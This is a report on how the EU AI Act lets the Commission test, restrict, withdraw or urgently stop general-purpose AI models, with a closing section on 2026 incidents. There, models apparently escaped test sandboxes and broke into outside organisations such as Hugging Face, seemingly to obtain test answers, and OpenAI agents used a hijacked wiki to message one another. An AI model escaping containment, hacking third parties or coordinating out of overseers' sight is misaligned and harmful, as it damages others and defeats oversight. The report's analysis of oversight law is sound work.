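### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation has a longer list, and the Commission's decision must specify which kinds of access it wants, on what conditions and by when. Each kind suits different questions:

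| Access | What a tester might use it for |
|---|---|
| API | Giving the model tasks and reading its answers, much as a customer would |
| Source code | Checking that a filter the company has described really exists |
| The model's parameters | Retraining the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, then measuring what it can do |
| Hosting infrastructure | Checking how well the company protects the model from theft |
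| The system's internal state during a conversation | Looking for signs that the model has recognised a test |
| Everything the company's employees can use | Trying versions with fewer safeguards |

Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Officials who only want to check a summary of the training data would struggle to justify demanding the model's parameters.

A company could grant access but still make testing impractical. If officials want to give the model 10,000 hacking tasks and the company allows 100 a day, the test will take more than three months. The Commission's decision can therefore set minimum speeds and volumes, and the company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

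The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. A company that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them well, or work out what officials suspect. But logs also help a company notice if somebody steals or misuses its model, and few companies would want to give outsiders an employee's access with no record of what they did. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and the company and the Commission could disagree about how much that is.

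A company that needs more time can ask for an extension before the deadline, giving its reasons. It could probably challenge the decision in the EU courts, but it would have to provide access in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision.

### Who carries out the tests

AI Office staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them. It can find experts through an open call, which it may also use to build a standing list, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

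When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the company under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. The Act requires experts to be independent of every provider, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify them. Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper information security.

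The company can object to an expert, and the Commission may then dismiss the expert if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that he or she does not meet the criteria. This high standard makes it hard for a company to delay a test by objecting to the experts. It also makes it hard for a company to remove an expert it reasonably suspects of ties to a competitor if it cannot prove them.

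### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission says members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity and most work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests advanced models. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as chair.

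The panel may send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 92, an alert about a concrete risk is a typical reason for an evaluation.

Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority must agree to issue it, which means at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. Only the panel can issue an alert, so an engineer who knew of a dangerous model would have to persuade panel members to act or use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

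The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to act on it, though any testing can take longer. If the Office asks for more details, the alert counts as incomplete until they arrive, so the decision can come more than two weeks after the original alert.

If the Office decides to act, it must inform the Board, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. It can also close the alert without acting. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a company.

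As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public record of a qualified alert or a compulsory evaluation, though an alert could have remained confidential. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, on the 23 November meeting, mentions neither. The panel had supplied questions for the requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and particular risks. The topics published for the Board's November meeting do not include a consultation about testing a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.

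### Whether the Commission can test a model before release

The day after the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". But according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times reported in September that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

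Article 92 does not specify when the Commission can evaluate a model or whether the model must already be on sale. The implementing regulation does not settle the matter either. It lists "internal access", which could cover unreleased versions, but never mentions them.

One provision of the implementing regulation supports the view that the Commission can test a model before its release. It allows the Commission to issue an interim measure that prevents a model from being made available on the market, which would be odd if the Commission had no authority over a model until its release. But an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

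The Act can be read either way on whether the Commission can demand access to a model before its release. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access from providers, and a company could refuse on the ground that it does not become the provider of a new model until it places the model on the market. The exemption for research and testing before release would support that argument. But some duties apply during development, and they would be hard to enforce if the Commission could not check anything until release.

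The Commission's case for testing a model before release is strongest when the model is an upgrade of one the company already sells. If both versions come from the same large pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model, which is already on the market. The case is weaker for an entirely new model, even if the company sells others and has notified the Commission of the new one. It is weaker still for a company's first model, because the company may not yet be a provider of any model. Stan's report is probably right about some upgrades, but its claim about new models goes further than the wording of the Act.

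Time would be a problem even if the law allowed the test. The company with the 400-billion-parameter model finishes training on 5 May 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 July. Suppose officials want to check its compliance and have not yet sent it a request for information:

| Step | Compliance check | Investigation of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Officials send a request for information | 5 May | Not needed |
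| The company replies | 26 May | Not needed |
| The Commission adopts its decision, two weeks later | 9 June | 19 May |
| The company provides access, a week later | 16 June | 26 May |
| Officials finish 20 business days of testing | 13 July | 22 June |

The compliance check ends 12 days after the launch. The investigation of systemic risk ends nine days before the launch, but only if the Office starts preparing on the day training ends, the Board answers quickly and the company does not ask for an extension. Officials could start earlier by testing the model during training, although further training might change the results.

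Article 92 does not require the company to postpone its launch during testing, or even after the tests reveal a serious problem. The Commission would need a separate measure to keep the model off the market. A power to test before release would therefore let officials object before the launch, but the company would not need their approval to go ahead.

The AI Office is also exploring a way to see unreleased models that might avoid the legal dispute. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-level access to a company's models, systems and staff over a long period. A workshop in January 2027 will consider, among other questions, whether that access should include models the company uses only internally. The workshop will not require companies to admit such evaluators,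 but it may influence what the Office regards as state-of-the-art evaluation, which Article 55 requires.

### The AI Office's capacity

Most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. They cannot spend all their time testing because they also have to read Model Reports, follow up serious incidents and assess companies' answers to requests for information.

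The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the comparison is rough because staff in other units also work on these models, for example on copyright. Pour Demain also has a stake in the debate, because Farrell, who works there, wants the EU to require authorisation for the most capable models.

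In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire another 53 people, but few of them may ever test a frontier model. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that they would handle the Office's new responsibilities for enforcing the wider Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

Important posts also stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). At that point the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser, a job that Euronews (2025) described as focusing particularly on testing and evaluating models. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, has since taken the post (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead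 Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He was appointed as the Commission was starting to enforce the Act, so the Office had to prepare for most of its new testing role without a senior scientist in charge.

Limited funding also constrains the Commission's testing. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with. The British institute does not have to enforce a law, so the gap in money for testing is probably wider than the gap in total funding. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

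The AI Office can buy some of the help it lacks. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, divided into lots for different risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. However, Christoph warns that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff.

### Why approval would require more capacity

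Suppose a thorough evaluation takes eight people three months. If 40 officials did nothing else, they could evaluate 20 models a year. If ten companies each developed three new models a year, the Office would fall ten models further behind every year.

Under the present rules, officials could test the 20 models that worried them most each year, and the other ten would go on sale untested. If every model needed a test and official consent, those ten would have to wait. After two years, the queue would contain 20 models, a year's work. A model that joined the queue then would be out of date by the time the Office approved it. The Commission would come under heavy pressure to approve models without proper checks, and such approvals would add little to the filing that companies already do.

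An approval authority does not have to run every test itself. The European Medicines Agency, for example, mainly reviews the data that companies submit and does not repeat their clinical trials. The AI Office could review Model Reports in the same way. But medicines regulators have established rules for running a trial and inspectors who check that companies follow them. The tests for AI models change from one generation to the next, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests before they could trust the results of the rest.

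A small testing team is more useful under a notification regime. Even if officials test only three or four models a year, every company has a reason to describe its results honestly when it doesn't know whether its model will be next. Tax audits work in much the same way. The threat is weaker while the Commission has yet to carry out a compulsory evaluation.

Outside experts could relieve some of the pressure. The Scientific Panel is more useful for choosing the right tests and interpreting the results than for adding labour, because its members have other jobs. If all 60 gave 20 days a year to evaluations, they would together do the work of five or six full-time officials.

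Specialist testing organisations could do more of the testing, but many of them gained their experience working for the companies whose models the Commission would want to test. If the Commission excludes everyone with a recent contract, it may lose the best testers. If it accepts them, a company could question the results of a test on its competitor's model, or the public could question a favourable result for a former client.

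The AI Office is already working on how to judge such organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop, for which the Office selected 20 organisations, on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The system is meant for evaluators that companies use to meet their own duties, but a similar one could one day help the Commission recognise bodies that test models before sale, like the notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems. Companies could then pay for the tests, and the number of officials would no longer limit how many models could be tested at once.

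This would answer much of the objection about staff numbers if there were enough independent testers. The Commission would still need its own skilled staff to check the testers' work, settle disagreements between them and the companies, and defend a refusal in court.

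## How the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model

If the Commission's tests reveal a serious problem with a model, it can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that the company change the model or remove it from sale. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses. In July 2026, the Commission also adopted a rule that allows it to stop a model urgently, before it has established an infringement. It is doubtful whether the Commission had the authority to adopt this rule.

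### Three kinds of measure

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The other conditions depend on the measure:

| Measure | Which models | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the Act | Any general-purpose model | They must concern the duties in Article 53 or Article 54 (appointing an EU representative) |
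| Steps to mitigate a risk | In practice, models with systemic risk | The Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Any general-purpose model | None |

Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is the most severe measure, but it has the fewest written conditions. The Commission would have to evaluate a model before asking a company to block questions about growing dangerous viruses, but on the wording alone, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model without evaluating it.

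EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably not let the Commission demand a withdrawal if a filter would deal with the risk. The Commission would also struggle to show that a withdrawal was "necessary" without test results or other good evidence.

Article 93 does not say that a company must have broken the Act before the Commission can ask it to withdraw a model. A company that has complied with the Act but whose model still turns out to be dangerous could argue that a breach is required, because the Act's recital on the AI Office's powers lists requests for measures among the ways of investigating "possible infringements" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164*). But recitals cannot override the articles, and the condition for mitigation measures concerns risk, not infringement.

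The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the main duties for models with systemic risk. If a company kept its model's parameters on a poorly protected server, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. But the Commission could request better security only if it evaluated the model and treated the weak security as a systemic risk. Otherwise it could only ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, or wait for the company to offer to fix the problem.

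The Commission has presented removal as a last resort. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the remark from AFP and notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not threaten to remove any particular model, and the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes removal as a step for "serious cases". Article 93 contains neither "extreme cases" nor "serious cases". As of early December, there is no confirmed public record of the Commission requesting any measure under that article.

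### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions work well for a model that the company runs on its own servers but badly for one that anyone can download.

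A company can switch off a hosted model quickly. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the company announced on a Friday that it would abruptly disable them, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul* (2026). The Commission could ask for a similar shutdown within the EU, or for a lesser measure, such as having the company stop accepting new customers, remove a feature or limit the model to vetted users.

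If the Commission withdrew a model, companies that had built products on it would also be affected. A hospital software firm, for example, would have to switch to another model, perhaps within days. Cornelißen advises developers to write their software so that they can change models by editing a setting, and project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk.

Even a hosted model may run on another company's computers. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, points out that providers routinely sell models through cloud platforms they do not control. The provider would need the platform's cooperation to restrict or withdraw the model there, and its contract may not guarantee this.

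If the company has published the model's parameters, it cannot get them back. BSA notes that such a model may still be running in thousands of deployments across the EU after its provider has stopped hosting it. The company could delete its own download page, ask other websites to delete their copies and warn users, but it could not disable copies on other people's computers. The Commission could reasonably fine the company for leaving its download page up, but hardly for failing to disable those copies.

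A recall is most useful for models that a company could also fix or restrict in other ways. For a downloadable model, the Commission would have to act before the first release to have much effect.

### Commitments instead of an order

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid a request by offering, during a structured dialogue, to reduce the risk. The Commission may then, by decision, make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to answer advanced virology questions only for verified laboratories and to have outsiders test the restriction every three months.

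Christoph likens this to competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without the Commission finding that they broke the law. The company keeps its model on sale, and officials get a safeguard without having to prove a disputed point about a new technology. But the Act provides for such commitments only to address systemic risks, so a provider cannot use them to settle a complaint about its copyright policy.

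It is less clear what happens if the company breaks its commitment. Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure, or it could open proceedings over the original problem. If it had already closed proceedings, the European Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations and proceedings allows it to reopen them. In competition law, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company directly for breaking a commitment. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 because the company had stopped offering some users the choice of web browser it had promised.

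The Commission often prefers to accept commitments from companies rather than issue orders. It has done so in dozens of competition cases since 2004. By the end of 2025, it had also made commitments binding under the Digital Services Act three times, twice for TikTok and once for the online shop AliExpress.

One of the TikTok cases led the company to withdraw a product from the EU market. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had skipped the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires before such a launch. It opened proceedings on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It later promised not to bring them back to the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding in August.

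TikTok had not needed permission to launch the rewards, but the Commission got them withdrawn within days by threatening an order. It might be able to do the same with an AI model. However, the rewards were a minor feature, and a company would probably fight harder to keep its best model on the market, particularly if it had released no cheaper model that customers could use instead.

### What happens if the provider refuses

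Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not expressly require the provider to comply. The Future of Life Institute derives a duty to comply from Article 53, which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. Either way, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses.

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a provider infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access to a model or refuses to take a measure the Commission has requested.

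Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore requests for information or refuse access. Article 101 contains no such lower maximum. The figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities or notified bodies, so Christoph may have taken them from there.

Two examples show how the ceiling works:

- For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, 3% is €900 million, so the maximum fine is €900 million.
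- For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. These are maximums, and the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

The fine gives the Commission much more leverage over the smaller company. If the larger company's EU sales of the model are €3 billion a year, the maximum fine equals less than four months of those sales, so the company might pay it and keep selling the model. The Commission could try to fine the company again for continuing to refuse, but Article 101 does not explain how repeated fines would work.

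Daily penalties would make it harder for a provider to resist a Commission order. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on setting fines, but *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation said when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation did not add these details. Article 93 also gives the Commission no express power to switch off a provider's servers or block access to the model directly.

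Besides being fined, a provider that defied a request would find its model harder to sell, because banks and hospitals would hesitate to buy a model that the Commission had asked its maker to withdraw. The prospect of lost sales is likely to influence a company with large European customers but have hardly any effect on one that gives its model away.

### The company's defence

The implementing regulation gives a company at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The draft had allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

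The company's reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. BSA objected that the company has no right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, both of which are standard in competition cases. The lack of an oral hearing could matter in a dispute about how to interpret a test, because the company's engineers might explain more by answering questions than in a written reply.

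After receiving the preliminary findings, the company can see the documents mentioned in them, with confidential parts removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named in advance by the company can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold particular documents even from them. The company's own researchers may therefore never see all the evidence about their model, for example if some of it came from a competitor.

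The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If a company stops breaking the rules on 1 September 2027, the Commission normally has until September 2032 to fine it. A request sent to the company in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035, and further requests could extend it to September 2037 at the latest. Time spent in court does not count toward these limits.

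The company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts can annul a request to withdraw a model if the request is unlawful, but they cannot replace it with a milder measure.

The 21 days to respond and the access to the file apply to fines. Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation provides them for a request to withdraw a model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, but the Commission would decide how much time to allow, and a court could later review that decision.

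### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider "before opening proceedings". The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that, on the evidence so far, the provider appears to have broken the Act. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

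The March 2026 draft contained nearly the same clause, according to Digital Watch and PPC Land (2026). During the consultation, CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete it, or at least to give companies a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supported the clause but wanted it to expressly cover models already on sale and to apply after proceedings had begun. The Commission made none of these changes.

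A Commission order can probably apply to a model already on sale, because a company makes a hosted model available each time it signs up a customer, not only on the day of release.

The rule that interim measures must come before formal proceedings is harder to avoid. Constantin reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Office opened formal proceedings against either company, the Commission might no longer be able to order interim measures over the same conduct. It could still request that the company restrict its model under Article 93, which has no such limit.

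The Commission may also have difficulty finding an infringement before a model's first release, because most of the duties begin when the company places the model on the market. Planning to sell a dangerous model usually breaks no rule, so the Commission would need an earlier breach, such as a missing Article 52 notice or a failure to assess risks that arose during development.

### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

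The AI Act does not mention interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions Article 93, and an order under Article 5(3) precedes any such proceedings.

CCIA Europe argues that the clause is unlawful because an implementing regulation cannot extend the powers in the law it implements. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in a 2014 case about the EU's job-search network, where it held that the Commission may use implementing acts to add detail to a law but not to amend or supplement it. CCIA Europe also argues that the AI Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance allow interim measures only against AI systems. An article on Verfassungsblog argued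 similarly that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the draft Code of Practice unchanged.

Uuk defends the clause by arguing that EU law allows authorities to act before they are certain of a danger, and that failures in one model can spread quickly to products built on it. These are good reasons for the power to exist, but they do not show that the Commission was entitled to create it. Both organisations also have an interest in the answer. CCIA Europe represents technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

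The Commission would have a better legal defence if it argued from competition law that its power to have a model withdrawn under Article 93 includes a power to stop it temporarily. In 1980, the EU's competition rules did not mention interim measures either, but the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could take urgent measures where it needed them to do its job effectively. The case began when Camera Care, a British shop, complained that the camera maker Hasselblad would not supply it. Hausfeld's *Broadcom* traces the Commission's interim powers in competition cases to this ruling.

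But the Court found the power to order interim measures in the basic law and did not let the Commission create a new power through its own procedural rules. When the EU reformed competition enforcement in 2003, the Council put interim measures in the main regulation and left procedure to the Commission. The Digital Services Act also has its own article on interim measures. Since lawmakers knew how to grant this power, its absence from the AI Act looks deliberate, or at least hard to fix through an implementing regulation.

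CCIA Europe therefore seems to have the stronger case, although a court might save the clause by reading it narrowly, treating an interim order as an early request under Article 93 that must also meet that article's conditions. Instead of suing in advance, a company could wait for an order and then ask the court to disregard the clause on which it relied.

The Commission may be able to avoid this dispute. Article 93 allows it to request a restriction without first evaluating the model, holding a structured dialogue or finding an infringement, and the implementing regulation confirms that it can use its powers before opening proceedings. Such a request has a secure legal basis, and Article 101 expressly provides for a fine if the provider refuses.

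The Commission could perhaps act against a chatbot even if it could not issue an urgent order against the model behind it. A chatbot is an AI system, and Christoph reports that the Digital Omnibus proposal gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on the provider's own model. Acting against the chatbot would not stop the company from offering the model through an API or as a download.

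### How the Commission has used interim measures

The Commission's powers in competition cases are better defined and carry heavier penalties than its powers over general-purpose AI models. Dechert's *EU Seeks to Impose Interim Measures in Broadcom Antitrust Probe* describes the company's rights in those cases, and slides from the College of Europe quote the rule on how long an order lasts.

| | Competition law | AI Act |
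|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | The Council's main regulation | The Commission's implementing regulation |
| Type of harm | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest |
| Company's rights before the order | Written objections from the Commission, access to the file and a hearing on request | None specified |
| Duration | A specified period, which the Commission can renew | None specified |
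| Penalty for disobeying | A fine of up to 10% of turnover, plus daily penalties | No separate fine |

The Commission has rarely used these stronger powers. According to Dechert, it considered interim measures in 13 cases between the Camera Care ruling and the 2003 reform, and ordered them in eight. In 2001, it ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data, but the General Court suspended the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this experience discouraged the Commission for nearly two decades. McDermott's *Interim Measures Imposed on Broadcom* also blames the heavy burden of proof and the risk of further court challenges.

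The Commission issued its next order in October 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom, less than four months after opening its investigation. The one after that came on 9 June 2026, when the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp again within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta said it would appeal (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

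The Meta order took about six months from the start of the investigation, long enough for an AI company to release a new model and replace it. Before issuing the order, the Commission sent Meta two sets of objections, and its decision had to answer Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full text). An order under the AI Act could be faster because the Act leaves out these steps, but a court would be more likely to suspend it for the same reason.

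Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission had not ordered any interim measures by the end of 2025. In the TikTok case, announcing that it intended to order them was enough to get the company to comply.

### Stopping a model compared with refusing consent

The difference from approval is clearest when the evidence is uncertain. The company in the earlier example plans to release its 400-billion-parameter model on 1 July 2027. Officials might finish testing on 22 June and disagree about the results. Some might think the model could help a graduate student make a dangerous virus, while others think it would help no more than a textbook.

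If the company needed approval before releasing the model, the officials could ask for more tests and keep the model off the market until they were satisfied. Under the AI Act, they have nine days to agree on a measure, hear the company and obtain a reasoned decision from the Commission. If they don't finish in time, the model goes on sale. They can still act after that, but if the company has published the model's parameters, people will already have copied them.

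The Commission would also have to defend its decision in court with the evidence it had on 30 June, whereas an approval authority could generally rely on the company's failure to prove that its product is safe.

Once the Commission has stopped a model, the company would in effect need its consent to put the model back on the market. Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation sets an end date for such a measure or a procedure for lifting it. The company would have to persuade officials that it had solved the problem, and the model would stay off the market if they did not answer. The company could also need consent for the model's successors, because the Commission treats later versions built on the same pre-training run as one model.

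## The OpenAI and Anthropic test escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The legal dispute that followed concerns whether a company has to tell the AI Office when an unreleased model causes harm.

### What the models did

Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had left the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently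 to get the answers to the test.

Two OpenAI models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, describes as a released product available in Europe. The other was an "internal-only research model", which had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

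In a similar case, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Outside researchers then revealed two more OpenAI incidents. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. The researchers said that in May, OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit anything.

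### What the companies told the AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reported their incidents privately to the Commission before the public heard of them. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying so on 31 July, but the article is unsigned and so a weak source.

OpenAI filed a formal report about the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed one about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic formally reported its own incident.

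News accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv wrote some days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned.

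### Requests in the autumn, and possibly proceedings

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to Stanciuc.

In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about the number of incidents implies that officials were not confident they had heard of them all.

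Commission officials were asking questions but had not opened formal proceedings, the step that can lead to a fine. Some of the October coverage suggested that they had gone further. Euronews wrote on 14 October that the EU "is investigating" both companies, and Constantin used similar words, which is fair as a description of the officials' questions.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to take this step against both companies, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. As of early December, there is no confirmed public record of formal proceedings against either company.

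Both break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. In any proceedings, the companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish them for something that carried no fine when they did it. This argument would be weaker for a failure that lasted beyond that date, such as leaving an incident unreported or continuing to test models in an insecure environment.

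### When a provider has to report an incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider's report on a serious incident to include possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, to also go to national authorities. The article does not define "serious" or specify when a delay becomes "undue".

The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), and legislators wrote it for AI systems. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

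- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition's reference to systems causes little difficulty when an agent hacks a company, because the agent's model and the software that lets it run commands arguably form a system. The definition fits badly when the problem involves only the model. If somebody steals the model's parameters, for example, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has yet suffered any of the listed harms.

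The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
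| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

If OpenAI had established on 17 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, its first report would have been due by 22 July. That report must cover basic facts such as the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company can leave out what it does not yet know if it records the gaps, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses the company has noticed can follow later.

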